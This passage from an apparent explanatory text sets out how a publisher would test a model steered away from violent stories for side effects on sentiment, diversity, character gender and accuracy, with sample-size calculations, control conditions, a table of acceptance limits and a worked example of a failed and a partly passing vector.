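The original model and the steered model each write ten complete answers to every prompt. For the stories, the publisher keeps sampling until it has ten peaceful ones from each model. Equal numbers matter when comparing diversity, because a larger sample tends to contain more kinds of ending.

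The number of prompts needed depends on the margin. Suppose the difference in average sentiment between the two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, and a method with no side effect would pass a margin of 0.05 only 61% of the time. With 800 prompts, the standard error is 0.014, and the method would pass 94% of the time.

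The controls show whether the measurements can be trusted:

- A second set of answers from the original model should pass every test of drift.
- The original model with an instruction to be cheerful should fail the sentiment tests.
- Forty random directions, matched by their divergence on the unrelated requests, show how much mood changes under any equal disturbance. A sample of 100 prompts is enough for these.
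- The original model with the instruction "do not describe violence" shows whether steering is worth the trouble, provided that it suppresses violence about as well.

No published standard defines how much drift is acceptable, so the publisher chooses these limits. The 90% confidence interval, computed by resampling prompts, has to lie entirely within each limit.

| Measure | Prompts | Acceptable result |
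|---|---|---|
| Stories containing violence | Stories | At most 2% |
| Sentiment | Unrelated requests | Within 0.05 of the original |
| Sentiment of peaceful stories | Stories | Within 0.05 of the original's peaceful stories |
| Effective number of endings | Stories | Within 10% of the original's peaceful stories |
| Main characters who are girls | Stories | Within 5 points of the original's peaceful stories |
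| False claims corrected, true claims confirmed | Messages | Neither falls by more than 5 points |
| Readers say the answer meets the request | All but the violent prompts | Falls by no more than 5 points |
| Readers say the answer fits the written replacement | Violent prompts | At least 90% |

An open-ended comparison of the peaceful stories would run alongside these tests. Any difference it reveals would be tested in the next round, with its own margin and new prompts.

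The publisher's current model would fail, since its excess shift of 0.30 is six times the margin of 0.05. Suppose the engineers rebuild the violence vector from examples with the same average mood. The recipes now differ in sentiment by 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03, so they pass. The peaceful stories are still 0.06 more positive than the original model's, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.08, so they fail. The engineers could steer less and allow a little more violence, or train the model towards the original model's peaceful stories. Either way, they would need new prompts for the next test, because the old results have already influenced their choice.
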